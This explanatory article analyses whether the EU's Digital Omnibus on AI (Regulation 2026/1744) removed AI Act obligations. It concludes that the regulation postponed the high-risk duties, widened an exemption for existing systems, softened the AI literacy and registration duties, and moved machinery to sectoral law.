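# Does the EU's Digital Omnibus remove the AI Act's obligations?

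## The claim and the law it is about

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed to amend it through the Digital Omnibus on AI (an "omnibus" is one law that amends several others). The EU was not dropping the Act's obligations, although many accounts gave that impression. The amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, keeps the Act in force but postpones the duties on high-risk AI systems, weakens or narrows some other duties, and adds a few new ones.

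### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to *AI Act*, the European Commission's public guide to the law. The highest level covers practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases. The guide now lists nine banned practices. Eight are from the original Act, and the amending regulation added the ninth, which covers AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material.

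Most of the argument about the omnibus concerns high-risk systems. These are lawful, but the Act places its heaviest requirements on them: risk management, data quality, technical documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Most of this work falls on the provider, who develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, has lighter duties. An Annex III system is high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. An Annex I system is high-risk because it is a product under EU safety law, or a safety component of one, like the AI in a surgical robot.

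Below the high-risk level, the Act mostly requires transparency. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and providers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form. The Act requires very little of other systems. According to the Commission, most AI systems pose limited risk or none, so most were never subject to the high-risk duties.

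A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Their providers must document the model, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks. The AI Office, a body inside the Commission, supervises compliance with this chapter. Providers and deployers of any AI system, whatever its risk level, must also attend to the AI literacy of their staff.

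The original Act brought these duties in by stages.

| Original date | What was to apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Prohibited practices; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including Annex III systems and the transparency duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Annex I systems |

The Act entered into force on a different date, 1 August 2024. A law enters into force when it becomes part of the legal order, but people must comply with a duty in it only from the date that duty applies. None of the AI Act's duties applied during its first six months in force. Official texts also confuse the two terms. The EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release that the EU's diplomatic service republished, gives 2 August 2026 as the date the high-risk rules were due to "enter into force". Those rules had been in force since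 2024 and were due to start applying on that date.

The high-risk duties had not yet taken effect when the amending regulation arrived in July 2026, so the EU postponed them rather than suspending rules that companies were already following. The original prohibitions and the duties on general-purpose models already applied and continued to apply. The AI literacy duty also already applied, and the reform softened it but did not remove it.

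### Five things that can happen to a duty

"Removing obligations" is a loose phrase, and much of the confusion comes from using it for quite different changes. Suppose a building law requires every owner to have their lifts inspected once a year, starting on 1 January 2030. Before that date, or after it, a parliament could do any of the following:

- *Remove* the duty: it deletes the article, and owners owe nobody an inspection.
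- *Postpone* it: the same yearly inspection starts in 2032.
- *Weaken* it: every owner must still act, but an inspection every five years is enough.
- *Narrow* it: the yearly inspection stays as strict as before, but only for buildings of more than four storeys.
- *Move it to another law*: the article leaves the building law, and a matching one appears in the law on machinery.

Delaying, narrowing or moving a duty is not always clearly different from removing it. If the postponed law also exempts lifts installed before 2032, the delay may come close to removal for those lifts. To the owner of a three-storey building, a narrowed duty will seem the same as a deleted one. Moving a duty to the machinery law is harmless only if that law contains the matching article by the time the old one lapses. Each of these complications has a counterpart in the amended AI Act, so a single verdict on "the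 obligations" tends to be wrong, whether it says they were removed or kept.

### Two proposals with nearly the same name

On 19 November 2025 the Commission published two separate drafts under the Digital Omnibus label. COM(2025) 836 ("the proposal") dealt with the AI Act. COM(2025) 837 dealt with data, privacy and cybersecurity law, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the rules on cookies.

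Parliament's researchers have treated the AI file as a separate procedure from the start (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Other writers have sometimes combined it with the data file. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026), a trade-press guide, presented the omnibus on 12 October 2026 as a single package amending the GDPR, the cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act. By then the AI half had been law for eleven weeks, while the data half was still a draft.

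The Digital Omnibus is still a draft. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that talks between the institutions could begin only once Parliament had settled its own position, and that the governments had rejected a narrower definition of personal data, one of the Commission's most contested ideas. In Parliament, the industry and civil liberties committees share responsibility for the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. In December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that a split inside the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, had paused the negotiations there.

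The two files are not completely separate, however. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a negotiating mandate for the data proposal, lists the AI Act in its full title among the laws to be amended. The Act could therefore change again through the data proposal, but for now nothing in that proposal alters anyone's duties under the Act.

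### From draft to law

A Commission proposal has no legal effect by itself. Parliament and the Council can each amend it, both must approve the same text, and that text must appear in the EU's Official Journal. The existing law applies in full until the new one enters into force. So from November 2025 until late July 2026, the AI Act's legal deadline for Annex III systems was still 2 August 2026, despite newspaper reports of a delay.

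The Council and Parliament both sought changes to the Commission's draft. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. According to the EPRS (2026), Parliament's research service, governments kept most of the draft but insisted on fixed dates for the high-risk duties, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They also brought back, in simplified form, a registration duty the Commission had wanted to drop, and added bans on AI that produces non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, lists fixed dates, a ban on "nudifier" apps, and lighter AI Act obligations for products already covered by sectoral safety laws.

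Negotiations then broke down. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that the two sides had talked for twelve hours on 28 April without a deal. Accounts of the reason differ along party lines. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), the Green group accused the EPP and the Commission's vice-president of stalling the talks, and warned that lawmakers might now miss the deadline for stopping the clock. Arba Kokalari, an EPP member and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, put the onus on the governments. In IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, she called on the Council to show that it was serious about cutting overlapping rules. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the talks. Under either account, companies still faced the original high-risk date, which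 was three months away.

The negotiators reached a provisional deal early on 7 May. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a repost of Parliament's announcement, says the deal aims to make compliance easier for providers while keeping the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach. On overlap with product law, the issue Kokalari had pressed, the negotiators agreed on a special arrangement for machinery.

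Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, up from 23 in March. The Council approved it on 29 June at a Luxembourg meeting of ministers for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs, as the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) shows; the Council can adopt agreed laws at a meeting on any subject. The presidents of the two institutions signed the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Its preamble gives urgency as the reason for the three-day interval, and the high-risk duties for Annex III systems would otherwise have started to apply only six days after the regulation entered into force.

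Anything written before that July describes a proposal, a negotiating position or a provisional deal, only some of which matches the law as adopted. The Commission's draft is a particularly poor guide on AI literacy and registration, because the legislators restored companies' duties that the draft would have removed.

### The forms the claim takes

In its most literal form, the claim is that the Digital Omnibus repeals the AI Act. No prominent politician, news outlet or campaign group appears to have said this, and the claim has no single traceable origin. It may come partly from confusion between two proposals that share the Digital Omnibus name. The data proposal would repeal three regulations and a directive, all listed in its title. They include the Data Governance Act but not the AI Act. This explanation of how the claim spread is a guess.

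People far more often say that the EU has delayed the AI Act, without saying which parts. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, published on 10 July, summed up the EU's deregulation drive as weakening the GDPR and "delaying the AI Act". The Brussels Times ran a similarly broad headline in June, *EU delays AI rules amid ban on controversial nudifier tools*, but the article correctly limited the delay to high-risk systems and the marking of AI-generated content. Politicians have used the same shorthand. During the debate on the June vote, Kokalari told entrepreneurs and engineers that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, the other lead negotiator, described the same text as extending certain timelines while "preserving the AI Act's architecture".

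Both quotations come from *AI Act*, the European Parliament's press release on that vote. McNamara's description is more accurate because, according to the same release, most of the Act's provisions would start to apply on 2 August 2026, as planned. Kokalari's fits the high-risk duties and little else. The original prohibitions had applied since February 2025 and the duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, and the reform moved neither date, so "delayed" is false as a description of the whole Act.

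Campaigners make a different charge, summed up by the word "rollback", that the EU is giving people less protection than it had promised. Even if no duty is removed, a weaker or narrower duty would be evidence for this charge, as would a long delay to a safeguard people were due to have. That makes it much easier to defend than the claim of repeal, and Reuters' phrase "watered-down" comes close to it. The legislators reject it. In the preamble to the amending regulation, they present the extra measures as help with compliance that does not reduce the level of protection the AI Act seeks. This is a statement of intent, and checking whether the text fulfils it requires examining the individual changes.

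The campaigners' strongest language, though, is often about the data proposal rather than the AI Act. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, was talking about the GDPR when it spoke of "the biggest attack on privacy rights in years", as Agence Europe's report on the November 2025 launch, *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework*, makes clear. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights organisations, called for the outright rejection of the Digital Omnibus on 17 March 2026, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) is mainly about the data proposal. So is EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break*, which was written after the AI file had closed and warns against weakening safeguards in the name of AI competitiveness. The data proposal is still a draft that may change or fail, so arguments about it cannot establish what has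 happened to the AI Act, where the text is final and each duty can be checked against it.

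## High-risk duties: postponed, and for some systems avoided

The AI Act still contains the duties on high-risk systems, but they start later. The Act has always exempted many systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, and the amending regulation postponed that date too. Some systems that would have had to comply under the original timetable may now never have to.

### What providers and deployers must do

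For a tool that screens job applications, risk management means finding and reducing the ways it could harm applicants, and human oversight means a recruiter can overrule it. Before selling the tool, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to show that it meets all the high-risk requirements. Providers of most Annex III systems do this assessment themselves, and only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor.

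The employer, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent staff to oversee the tool. Some deployers, mainly public bodies and companies that provide public services, must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system, to identify whom it could harm and how.

The legislators kept these duties, with some simplifications for smaller companies. The law firm Lewis Silkin writes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that the underlying obligations "remain unchanged" and take considerable time to prepare for. Article 1 of the amended Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), still lists requirements for high-risk systems and obligations for their operators.

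### From a conditional start to fixed dates

In the proposal, the Commission tied the start of these duties to the arrival of help in meeting them. The most important kind of help is a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A provider who follows one gets a presumption of compliance and does not have to prove separately that the system meets each requirement it covers. The mechanism had three steps:

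1. The Commission would confirm, in a formal decision, that enough support was available. This could be harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission adopts itself) or Commission guidelines.
2. A transition period would follow, lasting six months for Annex III systems and twelve months for Annex I systems.
3. The duties would apply on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, even if the Commission had confirmed nothing by then.

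If the Commission had made its decision on 1 February 2027, for example, the duties would have applied to Annex III systems from 1 August 2027 and to Annex I systems from 1 February 2028. A decision in September 2027 would not have affected either group, because both transition periods would have ended after the final dates.

Parliament and the Council kept the latest start dates the Commission had proposed, but dropped the mechanism that would have started the duties sooner if the standards were ready early. Under the amending regulation, the duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, a delay of sixteen months, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, a delay of twelve months.

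The legislators did not explain in the preamble why they dropped the link to standards, but they did mention legal certainty and the wish to avoid further delays in a passage asking the Commission to have standards and guidance ready "in due time". They probably chose fixed dates because companies can plan around a date more easily than around a decision that could come at any time. The request to the Commission appears only in the preamble, and the duties will apply on the fixed dates even if the standards and guidance are not ready.

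### Why the support was late, and where it stands

The Commission and the legislators both gave late standards as a main reason for the delay, but neither explained in the preambles why the standards were late. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 1 September 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo reported that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were still working on them. Raposo also saw a problem with their design, because the same standards are meant to serve healthcare, policing and education, and one that works in healthcare may be close to meaningless in the other two. This may partly explain the slow progress, though Raposo does not make that connection.

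Guidance is not finished either. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and its guidance on reporting serious incidents are drafts, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product safety law.

Standards were missing, and many member states had also not set up the enforcement authorities that the law requires. Laura Caroli argued in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards matter for a smooth start but are not legally necessary, because they are voluntary and a provider can show compliance in other ways. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing and certification companies, told Euronews (2025) that many states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Until they did so, she said, they could not approve the independent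 bodies that assess high-risk systems.

Caroli's argument weakens the case for the delay where providers assess their own systems, as makers of CV-screening tools do. They could have complied in August 2026 without a standard, at greater cost and with less certainty, although some countries might have had no authority to check their compliance. The shortage of outside assessors is a more serious obstacle for medical devices and other Annex I products. To ease that shortage, the amending regulation lets bodies already approved under product law assess AI systems, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the Annex I duties start, so those bodies will need approval under the AI Act to continue.

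### Monitoring and incident reporting

The delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, on high-risk systems. These sections contain the test for whether a system is high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the duties of the companies that make, sell and use them. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the general application date is still 2 August 2026, except for provisions with their own dates.

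It is unclear whether the delay also covers two duties that fall outside Chapter III. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor how their systems perform after sale, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a CV-screening tool could be one. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records both duties as applying from 2 August 2026 (*AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*). The Commission also gave August 2026 as the start of incident reporting, but that was in September 2025, before it had proposed any delay.

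Official guidance does not settle the matter. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the new dates for high-risk obligations in general and does not mention monitoring after sale. The amended Act itself suggests that these duties have little or nothing to apply to before December 2027:

- The test for high-risk status is in one of the postponed sections.
- The monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which no provider has to write yet.
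- The Commission's guidance on that plan is not due until 2 September 2027.
- Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. The only general exception is for the prohibited practices.

This reading seems the better one, but neither the regulation nor the Commission's answers confirm it.

### Systems that escape the duties

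Article 111(2) also exempts some high-risk systems even after the delay ends. If a provider puts a system on the market before the high-risk duties start to apply, neither the provider nor the companies using the system have to meet them, unless its design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

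artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Act*, a guide to the original law, describes the same exemption with a cut-off of 2 August 2026. The amending regulation replaced that date with "the date of application of Chapter III". This wording is careless, since the postponed sections now have two such dates, but the natural reading is that each group of systems has its own cut-off. On that reading, the cut-off for Annex III systems moved by sixteen months, as their duties did. The cut-off for Annex I systems moved by two years, from August 2026 to August 2028, although their duties moved by only one. The shifts differ because the original Act used a single cut-off for all high-risk systems, even though the Annex I duties were due to start a year after the others.

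The exemption covers a product line rather than individual units. In recital 39 of the preamble, the legislators explain that once a provider has lawfully sold one unit in the EU, it can keep selling others of the same "type and model" without additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. The Commission's draft contained almost the same explanation.

Suppose a company first sells a CV-screening tool to private employers in March 2027, along with a version for public authorities. A rival starts selling a similar tool in January 2028.

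| System | Under the amended Act | Under the original cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| The tool first sold in March 2027, design unchanged | No high-risk duties, even for copies sold years later | Duties from March 2027 |
| The same tool, significantly redesigned in June 2028 | Full duties from the redesign | Duties from March 2027 |
| The rival tool first sold in January 2028 | Duties from the first sale | Duties from the first sale |
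| The public-authority version first sold in March 2027, design unchanged | Duties by 2 August 2030 | Duties from March 2027 |

In early 2028 two employers could therefore be using nearly identical tools, only one of which had gone through risk management, bias checks and a conformity assessment. A provider with a product almost ready in autumn 2027 has a reason to make one sale before 2 December and then leave the design alone, even where a redesign would make the tool fairer. Discrimination law, data protection law and the AI Act's prohibitions would still apply, but job applicants would not have the safeguards written for high-risk systems.

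The exemption's value depends on what counts as a significant change, which the Act does not define. The original preamble treats the term as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which the Act does define. That definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), covers a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An exempt system never had an initial conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare the change with. The idea of a "unit" also suits a machine better than an online service that its provider updates every week. Providers of such services may find the exemption hard to keep, but this will remain uncertain until there is guidance or a court ruling. The explanation about types and models appears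 only in the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but cannot override its articles.

Published guidance on the exemption is unreliable. In late August 2026, the European Commission's answers still gave the old cut-off of 2 August 2026. They also gave public authorities until 31 December 2030, a date the Act sets for certain large EU databases and IT systems. The law firm Cooley has the right date, 2 August 2030, but lists it as a new deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities. The original Act already included that date, in a paragraph about systems already on the market. If it applies only to those systems, a public-authority version first sold in January 2028 would have to comply immediately.

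### The argument that delay amounts to removal

Campaigners rarely argue outright that the delay removes the duties, but the materials for the argument are in AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*. This article summarises a joint analysis by several rights organisations, including EDRi and Amnesty International. Put as strongly as possible, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. While the delay lasts, people affected by high-risk systems go without the safeguards.
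2. Some systems launched during the delay will stay exempt after it ends.
3. The EU has moved the dates once and could move them again.
4. A safeguard that is missing when people need it, and that may never arrive, has in effect been removed.

People lose protection during the delay. AlgorithmWatch points out that organisations already use AI in workplaces, public services, policing and migration. Someone rejected by a faulty tool in early 2027 gains nothing from duties that begin that December. Legislators argue that the duties could not have worked properly in August 2026 without standards or national authorities. The lack of authorities is the stronger reason, since the standards are voluntary, but neither reason helps the person rejected. The delay removes sixteen months of protection, but the duties still exist.

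The exemption is the best evidence for the argument that the Omnibus removes obligations. The high-risk duties will never apply to a privately used system that goes on sale before the new date and doesn't change significantly afterwards. The original Act made the same exemption for older systems, but the reform extends it to more than a year's worth of new products that would otherwise have had to comply.

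A further delay is possible but would not be easy, because it would take another amending law, and the last one arrived only days before the deadline. But it did arrive in time, and companies can make the same case again if the standards are still missing in mid-2027. AlgorithmWatch warns that powerful companies may come to treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. That worry is reasonable, but the dates are fixed under current law. Cooley and Lewis Silkin advise their clients to keep preparing.

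For some systems, but not all, the delay therefore has the same effect as removing the high-risk duties. The tool first sold in March 2027 avoids those duties as long as its design stays the same. The delay makes no difference to the rival tool first sold in January 2028.

Raposo makes the opposite complaint, that the reform changed too little. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only delayed the Act's problems, which lie in its design: unfinished standards, overlapping assessments, too few qualified assessors and unclear divisions of power between authorities. A later date solves none of these, and a provider waiting for a standard today may still be waiting when the duties begin. Noerr, a German law firm, had made a similar criticism in June, writing that the deal fell short of its aim of promoting innovation.

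Raposo wants less demanding rules and AlgorithmWatch wanted the existing ones applied on time, but both assume that the high-risk duties survive. Raposo's prediction about the standards may be right, since the legislators gave the Commission more time with no guarantee that it would be enough. But the change to Article 111(2), which Raposo does not discuss, is not "cosmetic", because providers who launch systems before the new dates and do not significantly change their designs afterwards may never need the missing standards.

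## Duties that were weakened, narrowed or moved to another law

Besides delaying duties, the amending regulation changes what companies must do and which products the duties cover. These changes are the main support for the claim that the omnibus removes obligations. Parliament and the Council softened the AI literacy duty and one registration duty. They also took AI in machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk regime, which the Commission had not proposed.

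### AI literacy

Article 4 of the original Act required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operated AI systems for them. CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act* explains that the duty extended to contractors. Companies had to aim for a sufficient level of literacy, but they did not have to guarantee that everyone reached it.

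The Commission's proposal would have removed this duty from companies. Instead, the Commission and the member states would have had to "encourage" companies to train people. The Commission argued that a single duty for all companies was ineffective and a particular burden on smaller ones. The proposal kept the separate training duties of organisations that deploy high-risk systems. The law firm Taylor Wessing fairly described the draft change as a "removal" and one of the most controversial in the omnibus.

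Two data protection bodies opposed the change in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026: the EDPB, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, and the EDPS, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. In their summary of the opinion, they recommended that companies keep the duty and that any new task for governments complement it rather than replace it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

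Parliament and the Council kept the AI literacy duty but softened it. Under the amending regulation, providers and deployers must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. The Commission and the member states must help them, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

Suppose an employer shows every recruiter the same half-hour video about its CV-screening tool, and afterwards none of them can explain what the tool does. Under the old wording, an authority could have asked whether they understood the tool well enough. Under the new wording, it can ask only whether the video was a suitable measure, given the recruiters' training and the applicants they screen with the tool. Doing nothing breaks the rule under either version.

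AI Campus, a German learning platform, welcomed the result as a pragmatic recalibration in its notice *EU AI Act* (2026). EDRi, AlgorithmWatch and seven other groups warned in a joint analysis of June 2026 that the duty may become less direct and harder to enforce. They are probably right about enforcement, since almost any training could count as support. But the legislators weakened the duty without removing it, so companies must still comply.

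### Registration of systems that providers consider low-risk

A system can appear on the Annex III list and still not count as high-risk. Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its system poses no significant risk if the system meets at least one of four conditions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) sets out:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
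- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment in one of the listed areas.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so a tool that scores applicants on their personal traits could not rely on any of the conditions. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format could probably rely on the first one.

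The provider reaches this conclusion without asking an authority first. Under the original Act, it had to document its assessment and register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to delete the registration duty and keep only the documented assessment, which authorities could request. The EDPB and EDPS objected that this would encourage providers to claim the exemption wrongly to avoid public scrutiny. EDRi and its allies added that authorities would not know whose assessment to request unless they knew which providers had exempted themselves.

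Parliament and the Council kept the registration duty but cut two items from the information that providers must enter. The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII* shows that Section B lost point 7, a short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk, and point 9, a list of the member states where the system was available. Providers must still enter their contact details, the system's trade name, intended purpose and status, and the condition they rely on, according to the European Commission's consolidated version of *Annex VIII*.

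The public entry will still show that the CV converter's provider relies on the "narrow procedural task" condition, but not why the provider thinks the task is narrow. The rights groups are therefore only partly right that the provider's reasons have gone from the entry. The loss of the country list may matter just as much, because a regulator or journalist in Portugal can no longer use these entries to find out which exempted tools are on sale there. Regulators can still ask for the full assessment, but the public cannot. These changes weaken the duty, but much less than the Commission wanted.

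The registration change is also unlikely to affect anyone before December 2027. Although the registration article is not postponed, Article 6 is, so providers have no legal test for claiming the exemption until then.

### A narrower meaning of "safety component"

An AI system counts as high-risk under Annex I if it is a product or a safety component of one, and if EU safety law requires an outside body to assess that product. The legislators narrowed both conditions. The Commission had proposed neither change, and had said its own amendments did not affect which AI systems the Act regulates.

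The AI Act originally defined a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Both criteria remain, but a part now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A new paragraph also excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, but the next paragraph still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

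A lift might have two AI systems, one that decides which car to send to which floor and one that stops the doors from closing on a passenger. The door system is a safety component. The dispatch system is not, as long as the worst result of a failure is a long wait, but it would be if a fault could open the doors between floors, however the manufacturer described the system.

EDRi and its allies worry that providers will present risky systems as tools for optimisation or efficiency. The test based on failure limits this risk because it depends on what could happen, not on what the provider intended. It leaves room for argument about how likely or serious the harm must be, but so did the original definition. The dispatch system would probably have fallen outside that definition too, so in many cases the new wording may not change the result.

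The change to the second condition is clearer. Some products need an outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. AI in those products no longer counts as high-risk under Annex I. The high-risk duties stay the same for everyone else, so both changes narrow the duties rather than weaken them.

### Machinery

The high-risk duties apply directly to AI in products covered by Section A of Annex I, such as toys and medical devices. Almost none of the Act applies directly to high-risk AI in Section B products, such as aircraft, and the requirements are supposed to come through each sector's own law. The amending regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B on 27 July 2026.

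To replace the lost duties, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230. It will do so through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Commission adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The new rules must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duties would have started for machinery.

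If the Commission meets that deadline, manufacturers will have most of the same duties under a different law. But the list of provisions that the Commission must carry over omits Article 26, which requires deployers to follow instructions and oversee the system. A factory that uses an AI-controlled machine would therefore seem to lose those duties, although ordinary workplace safety law still applies.

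EDRi and its allies object to the move, which they attribute to pressure from industry and the German government. They argue that machinery law deals with product safety and is not designed for problems such as bias, opacity or the monitoring of workers. The Commission's duty to reflect the AI Act's requirements addresses part of this objection. However, the Commission must add them as "health and safety requirements", and a check for discrimination does not fit easily under that heading. The objection about monitoring is weaker, because AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance is on the Annex III list, and Section B's special treatment covers only systems that are high-risk because of their link to a product.

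The more immediate danger is that the machinery rules come late. Legislators set the date "to avoid a legal gap", according to the preamble, but included no fallback. Machinery has already left Section A, so the AI Act's duties would not return if the replacement rules were not ready by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers would have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, but not the ones written for high-risk AI.

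To meet the August 2028 deadline, the Commission needs to adopt the rules by about the start of June, because Parliament and the Council then have two months to object to a delegated act. Either can extend that period by another two months, so allowing for an extension means adopting the rules by about the start of April. If either institution objects, the act does not enter into force.

Another new provision applies until machinery has its own AI standards. Manufacturers that follow the standards written for the AI Act are presumed to comply with the machinery rules on high-risk AI, but this helps only once those rules exist. Parliament, the Council or a member state could sue the Commission for failing to act, though a court ruling would not supply the missing rules.

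### Other product laws: Article 2(13)

Parliament and the Council chose a more cautious method for the products still in Section A. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit specific AI Act duties where a product law already gives equal or better protection of health, safety or fundamental rights, provided the Act's overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission can limit the requirements for AI systems and the duties of providers and others in the supply chain, but not the duties of deployers.

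The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts naming the systems and duties concerned. For example, if a medical device law already required equivalent technical documentation, the Commission could exempt manufacturers from the AI Act's documentation requirement. No duty changes unless the Commission adopts such an act and neither Parliament nor the Council objects.

Article 2(13) has not yet moved or removed any duties. A late decision under it would leave manufacturers with overlapping duties, whereas late machinery rules would leave workers and others near the machines with less protection. The article's effect will depend largely on how strictly the Commission judges equivalence, especially where a product law protects health well but has little to do with discrimination.

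### Lighter rules for smaller firms

The amending regulation extends several of the original Act's allowances for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) to small mid-caps, which EDRi and its allies describe as companies with fewer than 750 employees and annual turnover below €150 million. These companies can now use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The original Act also let microenterprises, the smallest firms, simplify parts of their quality-management system, and any SME without partner or linked companies can now do so.

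The Omnibus lowers the maximum fine for small mid-caps that breach the high-risk duties. The usual maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps it is now whichever is lower, as it already was for SMEs. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would therefore face a maximum of €3 million instead of €15 million. The Commission had proposed the same relief for small mid-caps fined over prohibited practices, but the legislators left that out.

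The rights groups argue that a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its AI can do, since a firm with a few hundred employees can sell surveillance tools. This is a reasonable objection to the lower fines, but it is less persuasive against the paperwork changes, because smaller providers' systems must still meet the same requirements and the amending regulation preserves the level of rigour needed to comply. These changes weaken some procedural duties and the penalties for breaching them.

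### Simplification or deregulation?

According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the EU institutions describe the adopted law as simplification without deregulation. In its proposal, the Commission had promised to cut administrative burdens without lowering the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. It estimated that businesses, national administrations and the public could save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment because, it said, the changes were "technical in nature" and left no policy options to usefully compare.

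The savings figure is of limited use for judging the law as adopted, because it was an initial estimate for a draft that would have ended the company literacy duty and the registration duty, both of which remain. An estimate of lower costs also cannot show that people keep the same protection.

The argument against an impact assessment is weak for those two duties. The Commission could have kept, softened or dropped each one. It chose to drop both, and the legislators then softened both, so there were real options to compare. "Technical" better describes changes such as the simplified documentation form.

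EDRi and its allies say the Commission relied too heavily on discussions with industry and made poor use of the Act's Advisory Forum. The Commission points to wider consultation, including a call for evidence in autumn 2025 that drew 513 responses. But those responses do not replace an analysis of who would lose protection, so the groups' complaint about the missing assessment still stands.

Their case for calling the reform deregulation also includes three changes to safeguards around the main duties:

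- Authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, must now use the AI Act's market surveillance authorities to get companies' documents under the Act. They keep any direct powers they have under other laws.
- Deployers can refer to a data protection assessment in their fundamental rights impact assessment instead of repeating it. The groups accept that this can avoid duplication, but fear that some deployers will treat the first assessment as a substitute for the second.
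- More companies can use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems.

The last change expands a permission and removes no AI Act duty, but it loosens a protection for people whose data companies use. The EDPB and EDPS wanted to limit the permission to cases where bias could cause sufficiently serious harm. Parliament and the Council did not adopt that exact limit, but they required the processing to be "strictly necessary", where the Commission had proposed only "necessary". They also limited the wider permission to biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination.

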